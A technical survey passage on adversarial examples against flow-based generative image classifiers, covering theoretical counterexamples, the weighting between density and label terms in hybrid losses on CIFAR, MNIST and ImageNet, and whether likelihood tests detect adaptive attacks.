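In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained networks to tell a sphere of radius 1 from one of radius 1.3 in 500 dimensions. One network made no errors on 20 million random test points, yet a gradient search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. They also proved that, for any classifier with a fixed error rate on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the dimension n grows. With a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, that distance is at most about 0.10.

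Those classifiers had no density with which to reject an input. The construction of Fetaya and colleagues gives the defender a generative model and a likelihood test. It has two equally common classes, 0 and 1, in d dimensions. Write U(a, b) for the uniform distribution over all points whose distance from the origin lies between a and b. The true distributions are

p(x|0) = λ₁ U(0, 1) + (1 − λ₁) U(1, 1 + Δ)

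p(x|1) = λ₂ U(0, 1) + (1 − λ₂) U(2, 3)

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are tiny mixture weights, unrelated to the generative weight λ. The model q has class 1 exactly right and simplifies class 0 to a single uniform ball:

q(x|0) = U(0, 1 + Δ)

q(x|1) = p(x|1)

Take d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, with Δ = 0.1, λ₁ = 10⁻⁵ and λ₂ = 10⁻¹⁰.

The volume of a ball grows with the d-th power of its radius, so the ball of radius 1.1 has 1.1³⁰⁷² ≈ 10¹²⁷ times the volume of the unit ball. Since q spreads class 0 evenly over the larger ball, it places only about 10⁻¹²⁷ of the class inside the unit ball, while the true share is 10⁻⁵.

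That error is enormous, but it occurs where data almost never fall. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q is the average log-likelihood lost by using q instead of the true distribution p. Inside the unit ball the loss is about 281 nats. It affects one class-0 image in 100,000, and class 0 is half the data, so the average over all images is about 0.0014 nats. The divergence in the other direction, which averages over samples from the model, is about 0.000005 nats. Ignoring the label in this two-class problem would lose ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so q is a near-perfect model by either measure.

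Inside the unit ball, Bayes' rule gives very different answers under the two distributions:

p(0|x) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂) ≈ 0.99999

q(0|x) = 1 / (1 + λ₂(1 + Δ)ᵈ) < 10⁻¹¹⁷

A point there almost certainly belongs to class 0, while q assigns it to class 1 with near certainty.

| Distance from the origin | Share of all data | True probability of class 0 | Model's probability of class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
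| Below 1 | 0.0005% | 0.99999 | below 10⁻¹¹⁷ |
| 1 to 1.1 | about 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 3 | about 50% | 0 | 0 |

The attack moves a class-0 point straight towards the origin until it enters the unit ball. Every point in the shell between radius 1 and 1.1 is within 0.1 of that ball, and nearly all of class 0 lies in this shell, so the attack works on almost half of all data. In 3,072 dimensions, most points in the shell lie near its outer surface and have to move almost the full 0.1.

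The likelihood test, which rejects low-density points, accepts the attacked point because its log-density is about 270 nats higher than the original's. In the unit ball, the class-1 component has a density of λ₂ divided by the ball's volume. Although λ₂ is small, this density is far higher than that of class 0 in the surrounding shell, where q spreads the class over 10¹²⁷ times the volume.

The general proposition is that for any small tolerance on the two divergences, any small step Δ and any level of confidence, there is a number of dimensions at which more than a third of the data are open to such an attack. Given suitable mixture weights, their inequality requires about 350 dimensions for divergences below 0.001 nats, Δ = 0.1 and 99.999% confidence. With 3,072 dimensions and the weights above, even a step of Δ = 0.01 produces a wrong answer with 99.9% confidence.

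### What the counterexample rules out

The proof rules out any guarantee that small attacks are detectable whenever the model is close enough to the true distribution in KL divergence. It does not show that a flow trained on a given set of images will fail to detect such attacks.

It also applies less generally to detection than it first appears. A two-sided typicality test would catch the attack as described, because the model assigns its highest density to the unit ball, which contains almost no data. An upper threshold on density could exclude the ball while rejecting one genuine image in 200,000.

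The attack works again with a small change that is not in the paper: Δ is reduced to 0.01, and every image also contains 3,072 values of Gaussian noise unrelated to the class. With the smaller Δ, the log-density rises by only about 7.5 nats. The noise has the same distribution under p and q, so it changes neither divergence, but it makes the log-density vary more between images. The log-density of n independent standard Gaussian values is a constant minus half the sum of their squares, so its standard deviation is √(n/2), or about 39 nats for n = 3,072. A rise of 7.5 nats is well within this normal variation, and a threshold that catches it would reject a large share of genuine images.

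It is harder to say whether training would ever lead to a model like q. A training set of 50,000 images has about a 78% chance of containing no class-0 image from the unit ball. On such a set, q has a slightly higher likelihood than the true distribution because it puts no class-0 probability in a region without class-0 examples, so maximum likelihood gives no reason to correct class 0. The class-1 half of the construction is less natural. The confident error depends on the model having learned that one class-1 image in ten billion falls inside the ball, and no realistic training set could teach it that. A trained flow might assign class 1 a higher, lower or zero density there, and the likelihood on the training images would not determine which.

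The sphere experiments offer some evidence that training on an average loss can make a classifier less robust. Gilmer and colleagues started one small network at a perfect solution, with no errors anywhere on either sphere, then trained it on the usual classification loss. The average loss fell, but within 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples. That loss was discriminative, so the danger of optimising an average is not limited to likelihood training.

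Fetaya and colleagues' models were robust on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. They also described Schott and colleagues' MNIST classifier as an existence proof that conditional generative models can be very robust. The theorem is compatible with both the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results.

### An exact model can be fragile too

The model in the shell example is slightly wrong. The following illustration, which is not from the literature, shows that a generative classifier can be fragile even when its model has no error.

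Suppose each image has two coordinates, and the two equally common classes are Gaussians with means (1, 0.02) and (−1, −0.02). In both classes, the standard deviation is 1 for the first coordinate and 0.01 for the second. The second coordinate separates the classes more reliably than the first, even though its means are much closer together. Its means differ by 0.04, which is four standard deviations, while those of the first differ by 2, which is two standard deviations.

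With the true means and variances, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds

log p(+|x) − log p(−|x) = 2(x₁/1² + 0.02 · x₂/0.01²) = 2(x₁ + 200x₂)

The classifier gives the faint coordinate 200 times the weight of the strong one. It is right 98.7% of the time, and no rule can do better. But each class mean is only (1 + 200 × 0.02)/√(1 + 200²) ≈ 0.025 from the decision boundary.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Distance from class mean to boundary |
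|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates, true variances | 98.7% | 0.025 |
| Second coordinate only | 97.7% | 0.02 |
| Both coordinates, 0.01 added to each variance | 85.1% | 0.47 |
| First coordinate only | 84.1% | 1 |

Dropping the faint coordinate makes the classifier 40 times harder to fool but lowers its accuracy by more than 14 percentage points. The classifier in the third row is a compromise that treats the faint coordinate as noisier than it is.

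The density is a weak signal of an attack. Moving from a class mean to the boundary lowers log p(x) by about 2.4 nats. Moving a total of 0.054, far enough that the classifier assigns 99.999% probability to the wrong class, lowers log p(x) by about 2.9 nats. That change might be noticeable in a two-coordinate image. If the image had 3,072 values and the rest varied independently of the class, the change would be small compared with the ordinary variation of about 39 nats, and any one-sided or two-sided test that keeps most genuine images would miss it.

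*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives the general theory of this effect, analysing maximum-likelihood classification of two Gaussians with a shared covariance. The classifier measures distance relative to the variance in each direction, while the attacker's budget is set in plain L2 distance. This mismatch makes the classifier vulnerable, and for a given total variance the vulnerability is smallest when all directions have the same variance. Training against an L2 attacker leaves the learned means unchanged but mixes the covariance with the identity matrix, which has much the same effect as the added variance in the third row.

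The example is evidence against the idea that modelling the whole image makes a classifier robust, but it does not show that likelihood training increases vulnerability. A discriminative linear classifier with enough data would converge to the same boundary, because that boundary also minimises its loss.

The preference for reliable coordinates can be an advantage. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compared the same kind of Gaussian classifier with logistic regression on artificial data. One feature had class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and another was a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The generative classifier put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, the paper's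 diffusion-based classifier was 79.4% accurate on the hardest group of images, against 32.2% for standard discriminative training. The reliable feature in the artificial data also separated the classes widely, so relying on it would help against small perturbations too, and the preference helps an attacker only when the most reliable feature differs little between classes.

The illustration also faces an objection about what counts as an adversarial example. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, defines the correct label through the true distribution. Under that definition, an optimal classifier has no adversarial examples if the data can occur everywhere in the input space. Gaussian data can, so once a point crosses the optimal boundary, the other class is more probable. The illustration therefore shows an adversarial example only in the everyday sense that a tiny change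 reverses the decision while the strong coordinate, the one a person would look at, stays the same. The shell example meets the stricter definition because the moved point still belongs to class 0 with 99.999% probability.

### Is the model or the data to blame?

Fetaya and colleagues raised this question themselves. For the shells, the model is to blame, because a classifier that compares the distance from the origin with 1.5 errs on only one point in 20 billion, and an attacker has to move an ordinary class-0 point by at least 0.4 to fool it. The same is true of the original spheres, on which *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) reports a classifier that is near-perfect even under attack. In the two-coordinate illustration, the data are to blame, since any classifier much more than 84% accurate has to use the faint coordinate.

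Real images have faint, reliable features of this kind. In another experiment from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, the researchers slightly altered CIFAR-10 training images so that a standard network would assign them to randomly chosen classes, then relabelled the images with those classes. The new labels looked wrong to people. A network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, so the invisible changes must have contained features that generalise. A generative classifier that models CIFAR-10 accurately would also learn these features and weight them by their reliability.

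In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) separated the two causes on more realistic data. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to each class of images, using photographs of faces and MNIST digits, and drew new images from the mixtures. Because they knew the true distribution of these new images, they could compute the optimal generative classifier and attack it.

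The result depended on the classes' smallest variances. If one class hardly varies in some direction while the other varies widely, a slight move in that direction makes an image implausible for the first class but leaves it plausible for the second. The optimal boundary then lies very close to the first class. When data on faces labelled male or female had this asymmetry, an average L2 change of 0.9 fooled the optimal classifier, and the attacked faces looked almost identical to the originals. When all components had the same small variance, the attack needed an average change of 3.3, which visibly altered the face. The theorems hold in any number of dimensions, but they guarantee robustness only up to half the distance between the classes' manifolds, which would be 0.02 in the two-coordinate illustration.

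Richardson and Weiss also trained discriminative convolutional networks on 15 datasets with equal small variances, and every network was easier to fool than the optimal classifier. For smiling and unsmiling faces, the average change needed to fool the classifier was 0.86 for the network and 3.14 for the optimal classifier. Training on up to a million images made no significant difference. This is evidence against a broad claim that generative classification works against robustness, because it was the more robust approach when given the true density and favourable data. A flow, however, has to learn its density from examples, and by the shell argument, a good likelihood score does not guarantee that it has learned the parts of the density on which robustness depends.

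Another explanation based on the data is that high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) derives a bound showing that, for a quarter of the images from a generative model of CIFAR-10, any classifier must be vulnerable to some change no larger than a tenth of the image's norm. But even adversarially trained networks failed at changes about ten times smaller, so this bound cannot account for most of their weakness.

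Later estimates for real images support the same conclusion. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) found that concentration, the tendency of even a small set of errors to lie near most of the data, was "not the sole reason" for the vulnerability of existing classifiers. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) estimated that concentration would still permit more than 93% robustness on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, up from an earlier estimate of about 82%, but they did not produce a classifier that reaches this level. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class concentrates in a small volume, as natural images plausibly do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise treats the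 results on spheres as a warning about geometry and considers them unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples on their own.

These estimates make it hard to attribute a CIFAR-10 classifier's fragility to geometry alone. However, they concern the best classifier of any kind, not the one that Bayes' rule derives from the true image density. Since nobody knows that density for CIFAR-10, the theory does not determine how much of a flow's weakness on this dataset comes from errors in its learned density and how much would remain if the density were exact.

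## The case that the weight between the two terms decides

A third view treats density training as a matter of degree, whereas the arguments for and against it mostly treat it as something a classifier either has or lacks. In the common training loss, −log p(y|x) − λ log p(x), the generative weight λ can be zero or any positive number. On this view, plain likelihood training produces poor classifiers because its λ is thousands of times too large, purely discriminative training (λ = 0) gives up a usable density, and the best setting lies somewhere in between. Ardizzone and colleagues made this case for flows in 2020, using a loss from information theory.

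### Putting the published weights on one scale

The papers write the balance in different ways, and the same symbol can mean different things. Plain class-conditional likelihood has λ = 1. Fetaya and colleagues also trained flows with a reweighted loss, which divides the class-conditional term by the number of input values, D, and adds a label term at full strength:

−log p(x|y)/D − log p(y|x)

Splitting log p(x|y) by Bayes' rule gives the label term a total factor of 1 + 1/D and log p(x) a factor of 1/D. Dividing both by 1 + 1/D gives log p(x) a weight of λ = 1/(D + 1), which is 1/3,073 on CIFAR-10.

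Ardizzone and colleagues multiply the label term by β, so λ = 1/β. They usually report γ = β/D instead, which makes λ = 1/(γD). At γ = 1 on CIFAR-10, λ is 1/3,072, practically the same as in the reweighted loss. They also multiply the whole loss by 2/(1 + γ) to keep its size steady as γ varies, but this does not affect the balance between the two terms.

The β of Mackowiak and colleagues looks like the same quantity, but one can infer from their test results that it is rescaled by a constant. As their density loss rises from −3.11 to 27.68, the bits per dimension rise from 2.59 to 47.01, or 1.44 bits per unit of loss, which is the conversion from nats to bits. The density loss must therefore be an average over the D = 150,528 values of an input image (224 × 224 × 3), so λ = 1/(Dβ). Their β = 1 means λ = 1/D, and plain class likelihood (λ = 1) would need a β of about 0.000007.

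Nalisnick and colleagues use λ itself, which they set to a multiple of 1/D. The product λD makes it easier to compare datasets with different image sizes.

| Objective | Published weight | λ | λD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain class likelihood | None | 1 | D |
| Reweighted loss of Fetaya and colleagues | 1/D on log p(x\|y) | 1/(D + 1) | Just under 1 |
| Bottleneck loss of Ardizzone and colleagues | β = γD on the label | 1/(γD) | 1/γ |
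| ImageNet loss of Mackowiak and colleagues | β on the label, density averaged over inputs | 1/(βD) | 1/β |
| Hybrid loss of Nalisnick and colleagues | λ on log p(x) | λ | 0 to 10 |

### From the information bottleneck to a weighted loss

The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000, is a criterion for choosing a representation Z of an input X that will serve to predict a label Y. It minimises

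I(X; Z) − β I(Y; Z)

where I is mutual information. A low I(X; Z) means that the representation has dropped most of the input's detail, and a high I(Y; Z) means that it has kept what matters for the label. Mackowiak and colleagues call this "the ideal loss function for robust classification" from an information-theoretic point of view.

This criterion cannot be applied to a flow without modification. The latent code determines the image exactly, and specifying a continuous value exactly takes infinitely many digits, so I(X; Z) is infinite for every flow. The loss is therefore always infinite too, and cannot be used to distinguish good flows from bad ones.

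Ardizzone and colleagues made the mutual information finite by adding a little Gaussian noise ε to the image before it enters the network. The latent code is then f(x + ε), which determines x only up to the noise. They set the noise's standard deviation σ to 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step. Noise this small is far too weak to serve as a defence in itself. In 25 trial models with σ between 0.0001 and 1, neither the losses nor the performance depended on σ below about 0.001.

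They then replaced mutual information with a quantity they could compute, the mutual cross-information. It averages over real data, like mutual information, but uses the model's probabilities q inside the logarithm. For the image and its noisy latent code, it is the average of

log q(z|x) − log q(z), with z = f(x + ε)

Given x, the only randomness in z comes from the noise. Because the noise is small, the flow is almost linear over its range, so z is approximately Gaussian with mean f(x) and covariance σ²J(x)J(x)ᵀ. The average of log q(z|x) is then the negative entropy of that Gaussian:

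−log |det J(x)| − D log σ − (D/2) log(2πe)

The last two terms do not depend on the network. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.001, −D log σ alone comes to about 21,200 nats, far more than anything training could change. Dropping these constants leaves

−log q(z) − log |det J(x)|

which is the ordinary negative log-likelihood of a flow, evaluated on the noisy image. Its latent distribution is a mixture with one Gaussian per class. The label half of the bottleneck turns into the familiar cross-entropy, −log p(y|x), with a factor of β. After division by β, the whole objective is the common loss with λ = 1/β.

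This derivation is a principled way to reach the weighted loss, but it keeps less of the bottleneck's rationale than one would expect from the name. An invertible map preserves mutual information, so I(X; f(X + ε)) equals I(X; X + ε) for every flow, and training cannot change this quantity or the information about the label. Training reduces only the excess of the cross-information of image and code over the true mutual information. This excess equals the KL divergence from the true density of the noisy images to the model's density. A lower cross-information therefore means a better density model, and the latent code still contains all the detail of the noisy image.

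Discriminative bottleneck methods discard most of the input, and Ardizzone and colleagues distinguish their approach from those methods. Evidence that bottlenecks improve robustness in other networks is therefore weak evidence for flows. For example, *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance Extended Information Bottleneck* (Jeong, 2023) reports better certified adversarial robustness, meaning a proven guarantee that no change below a given size alters the label. Its training scheme mixes discriminative and generative terms, but it uses an autoencoder rather than a flow.

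### What the weight does to the classes

At λ = 1, the gradient on a latent code contains no repulsion from rival classes. The same calculation for any λ shows how much repulsion a given weight restores. Let μ̄ be the average of the class means, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently assigns to the classes. Leaving the determinant aside, gradient descent moves the latent code z of an image from class y in the direction

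λ(μᵧ − z) + (1 − λ)(μᵧ − μ̄)

The λ term pulls the code z towards the mean of its own class. The other term pushes z away from the wrong classes that the model considers probable, and this push shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. Gradient descent also moves the means. If the model gives a wrong class k the probability p(k|x), descent pushes that class's mean μₖ away from z in proportion to (1 − λ)p(k|x).

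With λ = 1, each class mean settles at the average of that class's latent codes, and nothing keeps the means of different classes apart. According to Ardizzone and colleagues, the means then tend to converge, and the flow's model of images depends little on class. Images they sampled from such a flow looked much the same for every class.

Setting λ = ½ would restore half of the repulsion, which might be enough if repulsion were all that mattered, but the label would still account for only a few nats in a loss of thousands. The density loss of Fetaya and colleagues' CIFAR-10 flow is about 2.4 nats per input value, close to the 2.3 nats of information in the label, so the two terms are similar in size only when λ is near 1/D, where D is the number of input values.

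An experiment by Ardizzone and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a flow on plain class likelihood but fixed the class means on a sphere so that they could not collapse. The error on CIFAR-10 fell from 61.75% to 40.04%, which is still about four times the error at γ = 1. Keeping the class means separate helps, but enough of the network's capacity must also go toward distinguishing the classes.

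If the label term is strong and the training labels are completely certain, the means drift apart without limit, because moving them further apart always lowers the loss a little more. Ardizzone et al. and Mackowiak et al. both prevented this with label smoothing, which replaces each certain label with a slightly uncertain one.

### Accuracy against density on CIFAR

Ardizzone and colleagues compared the settings on CIFAR-10 using networks with the same number of parameters and the same training procedure. Some networks were flows and others were purely discriminative, including an invertible i-RevNet-type network and an ordinary residual network (ResNet).

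| Model | λ | Error | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, density only | No label term | – | 4.80 |
| Flow, plain class likelihood | 1 | 61.75% | 4.81 |
| Flow, class likelihood with fixed means | 1 | 40.04% | 4.83 |
| Flow, γ = 1 | 1/3,072 | 10.27% | 5.25 |
| Flow, label only | 0 | 8.72% | 17.27 |
| Invertible classifier | 0 | 9.22% | – |
| ResNet | 0 | 6.51% | – |

Reducing λ from 1 to 1/3,072 cut the error by a factor of six and worsened the density by 0.44 bits per dimension. The paper describes this compromise as 10% worse on each measure than the extremes. The density is close to that, at 9% worse than with density training alone, but the error is 18% higher than that of the label-only flow.

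The density term also accounts for less than half of the gap to the ResNet. At γ = 1, the flow's error rate is 3.76 percentage points higher than the ResNet's. Removing the density term still leaves a gap of 2.21 points, which comes from using this invertible architecture.

The 0.44 bits per dimension amount to about 940 nats per image, so the flow that misclassifies most images is a much better model by joint likelihood.

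The compromise did best on calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Ardizzone and colleagues grouped predictions by confidence and measured the largest gap between the two in any group. The gap was 3.25 percentage points at γ = 1, compared with 13.94 for the label-only flow, 29.29 for the ResNet and 30.58 for plain class likelihood. They had expected the purely generative classifier to be well calibrated, and suggested that its predictions were too noisy and inaccurate to show any benefit.

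More density weight, by contrast, generally improved the detection of unusual images. One experiment added faint random noise to CIFAR-10 images and used a typicality test to detect the noisy ones. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation, the density-only flow scored 91%, the flow at γ = 1 scored 77%, and the label-only flow scored 50%. Random noise is not an attack, but the result shows that the density can lose much of its sensitivity to small changes even when the bits per dimension remain reasonably good.

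The best setting changed when the task became harder. On CIFAR-100, which has the same image size but 100 classes, plain class likelihood gave an error of 97.92%, barely better than guessing. Flows at γ = 1 and γ = 10 behaved almost like the label-only flow. The useful compromise was at γ = 0.1, with 4.94 bits per dimension and an error of 42.57%, compared with 33.78% for the label-only flow. Ardizzone and colleagues attribute the shift to the larger label loss on a harder task, which gives the label term more influence at the same γ. The same λ can therefore balance the two terms differently on different datasets, even when the images are the same size.

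### Other datasets

Nalisnick and colleagues had varied λ a year earlier in their Glow-based hybrids for MNIST and SVHN.

| λD | MNIST error | MNIST bits per dimension | SVHN error | SVHN bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67% | 81.80 | 4.26% | 15.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.73% | 1.83 | – | – |
| 0.1 | – | – | 4.86% | 3.35 |
| 1 | 2.22% | 1.26 | 5.23% | 2.40 |
| 10 | 4.01% | 1.25 | 7.27% | 2.23 |

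A very small weight gives most of the improvement in density. On MNIST, λD = 0.01 improved the score from 81.80 to 1.83 bits per dimension and added only 0.06 percentage points of error. Beyond some point, raising the weight further adds more error and improves density less. Going from λD = 1 to 10 on MNIST improved the density by 0.01 bits and nearly doubled the error. On SVHN, the step from 0.1 to 1 improved the density by 0.95 bits and added 0.37 points of error, while the next step improved it by 0.17 bits and added 2.04 points.

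The ImageNet results of Mackowiak and colleagues cover a finer range of weights.

| β | λD | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 67.30% | 4.34 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 71.73% | 6.14 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 73.69% | 8.72 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 74.59% | 12.35 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 75.54% | 17.43 |
| 32 | 1/32 | 76.18% | 22.68 |
| Label only | 0 | 76.27% | 47.01 |

A flow trained on density alone scored 2.59 bits per dimension, and an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 77.40% accuracy. Accuracy changes smoothly with the weight, as the view of λ as a dial suggests. A model that gives all 256 brightness levels equal probability scores 8 bits per dimension on any image. The ImageNet flows beat this uniform model only at β = 1 and β = 2, where their accuracy is about 9 and 4.5 points lower than the label-only flow's. From β = 4 upwards, they score worse than the uniform model. These flows are generative classifiers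 by construction, and their densities may still rank some images usefully, but they do not describe photographs well.

The same weight also has different effects on different datasets, even though averaging the density over the input values should make weights comparable. At λD = 1, the CIFAR-10 flow made 1.55 percentage points more errors than its label-only version, while the ImageNet flow made 9 points more. The ImageNet flow's density score was also further from that of its density-only version, by 1.75 bits per dimension compared with 0.45 for CIFAR-10.

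### The same weight in different networks

Two flows trained on CIFAR-10 with practically the same λ gave very different results, which is the strongest evidence that λ is not the only thing that matters. With their reweighted loss, Fetaya and colleagues reached 83.2% accuracy and 3.54 bits per dimension. At γ = 1, Ardizzone and colleagues reached 89.7% accuracy and 5.25 bits per dimension, so their flow is a much better classifier but a much worse density model.

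Fetaya and colleagues trained a large Glow model for 150 passes through the data, while Ardizzone and colleagues modelled their flow on a ResNet and trained it for 450 passes with a typical ResNet schedule. The densities are not exactly comparable, because Fetaya and colleagues padded each image with channels of random noise, which gives an invertible network more dimensions to work with. Padding is unlikely to account for a difference of 1.7 bits per dimension, though, so the choice of network probably matters a great deal.

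Fetaya and colleagues also changed the latent distribution while keeping the same kind of flow. Their split prior reserves a small part of the latent code, zₛ, for the class, with one entry per class. Given class y, zₛ follows a Gaussian centred on the one-hot vector for y, and the rest of the code is Gaussian given y and zₛ. The extra label loss uses zₛ as the class scores of an ordinary classifier, which leaves most of the code free to model the density. Because this loss is computed from zₛ alone rather than from the model's full p(y|x), the split prior has no exact λ.

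| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST bits per dimension | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain class likelihood | 96.9% | 0.95 | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Reweighted loss | 99.0% | 1.10 | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Split prior | 99.3% | 1.00 | 84.0% | 3.53 |

The split prior was better than reweighting on both measures and both datasets. On MNIST, it recovered two thirds of the density that reweighting had lost, but on CIFAR-10 the improvement was slight. Replacing the Gaussians with distributions that tolerate outliers better, such as the Laplace and Cauchy, made no significant difference.

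The type of invertible layer also matters. Chen and colleagues report that residual flows outperform networks built from coupling blocks when one model both classifies and estimates density. They attribute this to the structure that coupling blocks impose on the network, which can hinder learning features that suit both tasks.

In *Invertible DenseNets with Concatenated LipSwish*, Perugachi-Diaz, Tomczak and Bhulai (2021) extended residual flows by using dense layers inside each residual block. These layers pass on their input alongside a transformed copy of it. If neither part stretches distances by more than a factor of 1, the pair can stretch them by at most √2, so dividing by √2 keeps the block invertible. With slightly fewer parameters than a residual flow (24.9 million against 25.2 million), the new network improved the density on CIFAR-10 from 3.28 to 3.25 bits per dimension. Perugachi-Diaz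 and colleagues also report that it outperforms residual flows as a hybrid model.

λ selects a point on a trade-off curve, and the network and latent distribution determine where that curve lies. Comparing values of λ is informative within one family of models, but much less so between papers.

### When labels are scarce

In all the experiments with fully labeled data, the smallest density-term weight tested, usually zero, gave the lowest error. The density term reduced accuracy but had other benefits. There is some evidence that a moderate weight can improve accuracy when labels are scarce.

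Ohtsubo, Matsukawa and Suzuki (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification with Deep Invertible Hybrid Models*, trained a Glow model to recognise new classes from a few examples each. The model averages the latent codes of each class's examples to get a prototype, then gives higher probability to classes whose prototypes are closer to the new image's code. The density term also uses unlabelled images, which can come from outside the labelled classes. Their β multiplies log p(x), so it equals λ and has the reverse of its meaning in the bottleneck papers.

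Ohtsubo and colleagues found that a model with an intermediate weight λ classified ordinary images more accurately than either the purely discriminative or the purely generative version. This agrees with Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan's proof that, for linear models, a discriminative model is more accurate with unlimited data, but a generative model needs fewer examples to get close to its own limiting accuracy. The image result supports an intermediate λ for learning from few labels, but it doesn't show which λ is best against an attacker.

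### Does a smaller weight make the classifier less sensitive?

Nalisnick and colleagues offered a reason to expect that a lower λ improves robustness to changes in the input. The density includes the term log |det J(x)|, so maximising it rewards large derivatives of the latent code with respect to the image. Regularisation methods have long done the opposite, adding a penalty on the size of the Jacobian so that small input changes have small effects. Lowering λ takes away part of the reward, which Nalisnick and colleagues interpret as a Jacobian penalty of weight 1 − λ. The common loss can indeed be written as

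−log p(x, y) + (1 − λ)[log p(z) + log |det J(x)|]

This argument favours as little generative weight as possible. The bottleneck view instead supports a larger weight, because λ is the relative weight on I(X; Z), the term meant to remove irrelevant detail. If the bottleneck reasoning carried over to flows, a higher λ should make the classifier more robust but somewhat less accurate.

The Jacobian argument has a weak point in the other term inside the brackets. Lowering λ also weakens log p(z), which holds the latent codes near the centre of their distribution and so discourages stretching. A one-dimensional calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how the two effects combine. Take an input with mean zero and standard deviation s, a flow f(x) = ax with a > 0, and a standard Gaussian for the latent code. Apart from a constant, the average density loss is

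λ(a²s²/2 − log a)

This is smallest at a = 1/s for every positive λ. A smaller weight leaves that optimal amount of stretching unchanged and only reduces the penalty when the label term moves the flow away from it.

Nalisnick and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and suggested changing the variance of the latent Gaussian so that only the Jacobian term loses weight. (The variance would have to be multiplied by λ, though the paper gives the factor as 1/λ.) The loss in the example becomes

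a²s²/2 − λ log a

and its minimum moves to a = √λ/s. At λ = 1/3,072, every latent value shrinks by a factor of about 55. But the linear classifier on top can multiply its weights by 55 and make exactly the same predictions, so an attacker would need the same change to the image as before. The shrinkage helps only if something also limits the classifier's weights.

The determinant is also a poor measure of sensitivity, because it multiplies together the stretching in all directions. A map that multiplies one coordinate by 100 and another by 0.01 has a determinant of 1, the same as a map that leaves both unchanged. An attacker would perturb the input along the coordinate that the first map magnifies, but a penalty on the determinant would be the same for both maps.

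The argument still has some merit. The result a = 1/s means that density training stretches an image most in the directions where real images vary least, such as the faint coordinate in the earlier example with two Gaussian classes. Lowering λ gives the label term more influence over how much the classifier relies on such directions, which can equally reduce or increase that reliance. At λ = 0, where sensitivity should be lowest according to the Jacobian argument, the loss no longer contains the Jacobian, so any limit on stretching has to come from the architecture or the label term.

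## Whether the likelihood exposes attacked images

Whatever the generative weight, the density of a classifier with one shared flow can protect it only if a likelihood test rejects attacked images as improbable. Song and colleagues had found that ordinary attacks lower the likelihood under a PixelCNN. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) repeated that experiment and then tried an attacker that knew about the test.

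Uesato and colleagues' PixelCNN scored 3.02 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images. A threshold of 4.68 bits per dimension rejected 1% of unmodified images and 99.7% of images that PGD had altered by up to 8 brightness steps per value. They then added the PixelCNN's weighted negative log-likelihood to the loss that PGD minimises. The same threshold rejected none of the resulting images, which were on average more probable under the model than the originals.

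In that experiment, separate networks supplied the label and the density. Li and colleagues had argued that a single model supplying both would be harder to fool. For flows, the main test of that idea is still the experiments that Fetaya and colleagues published in 2019 and 2020.

### The attacks on Glow classifiers

Fetaya and colleagues attacked their Glow-based class-conditional flows, which were about 99% accurate on MNIST and 83% to 84% on CIFAR-10. An attack counted as a success only if the L2 norm of its perturbation was at most 1.5 on MNIST or 33/255 on CIFAR-10. The likelihood test rejected any image that scored above 1.4 bits per dimension on MNIST or 4.0 on CIFAR-10.

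All MNIST test images pass their threshold, but only 78.6% of CIFAR-10 test images do. A threshold that rejects so many genuine images would be impractical in use, but it makes the attacker's task harder. A typical CIFAR-10 image scores about 3.53 bits, so its log-likelihood can still fall by about 1,000 nats before the test rejects it, while a wrong label with 99.999% confidence needs a gap of only about 14 nats between classes. On MNIST, the log-likelihood can fall by about 210 nats for a model that scores 1.10 bits.

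Each cell of the published results table holds two percentages. The figure in brackets is the share of attacks that fooled the classifier within the budget, whether or not the test caught them. The figure before it is the share that both fooled the classifier and passed the test. For example, a hypothetical 2% (90%) would describe a classifier that is easy to fool and a detector that catches nearly every attempt. One CIFAR-10 cell reads 0% (0%), which would mean that the attack never fooled the classifier. That is hard to believe of these models, and it is probably a misprint.

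The ordinary CW attack fooled the classifiers, but the likelihood test nearly always detected it. The detection-aware version, which adds a penalty for exceeding the threshold, went undetected in at most 6% of CIFAR-10 cases. On this evidence alone, the test looks like a good defence.

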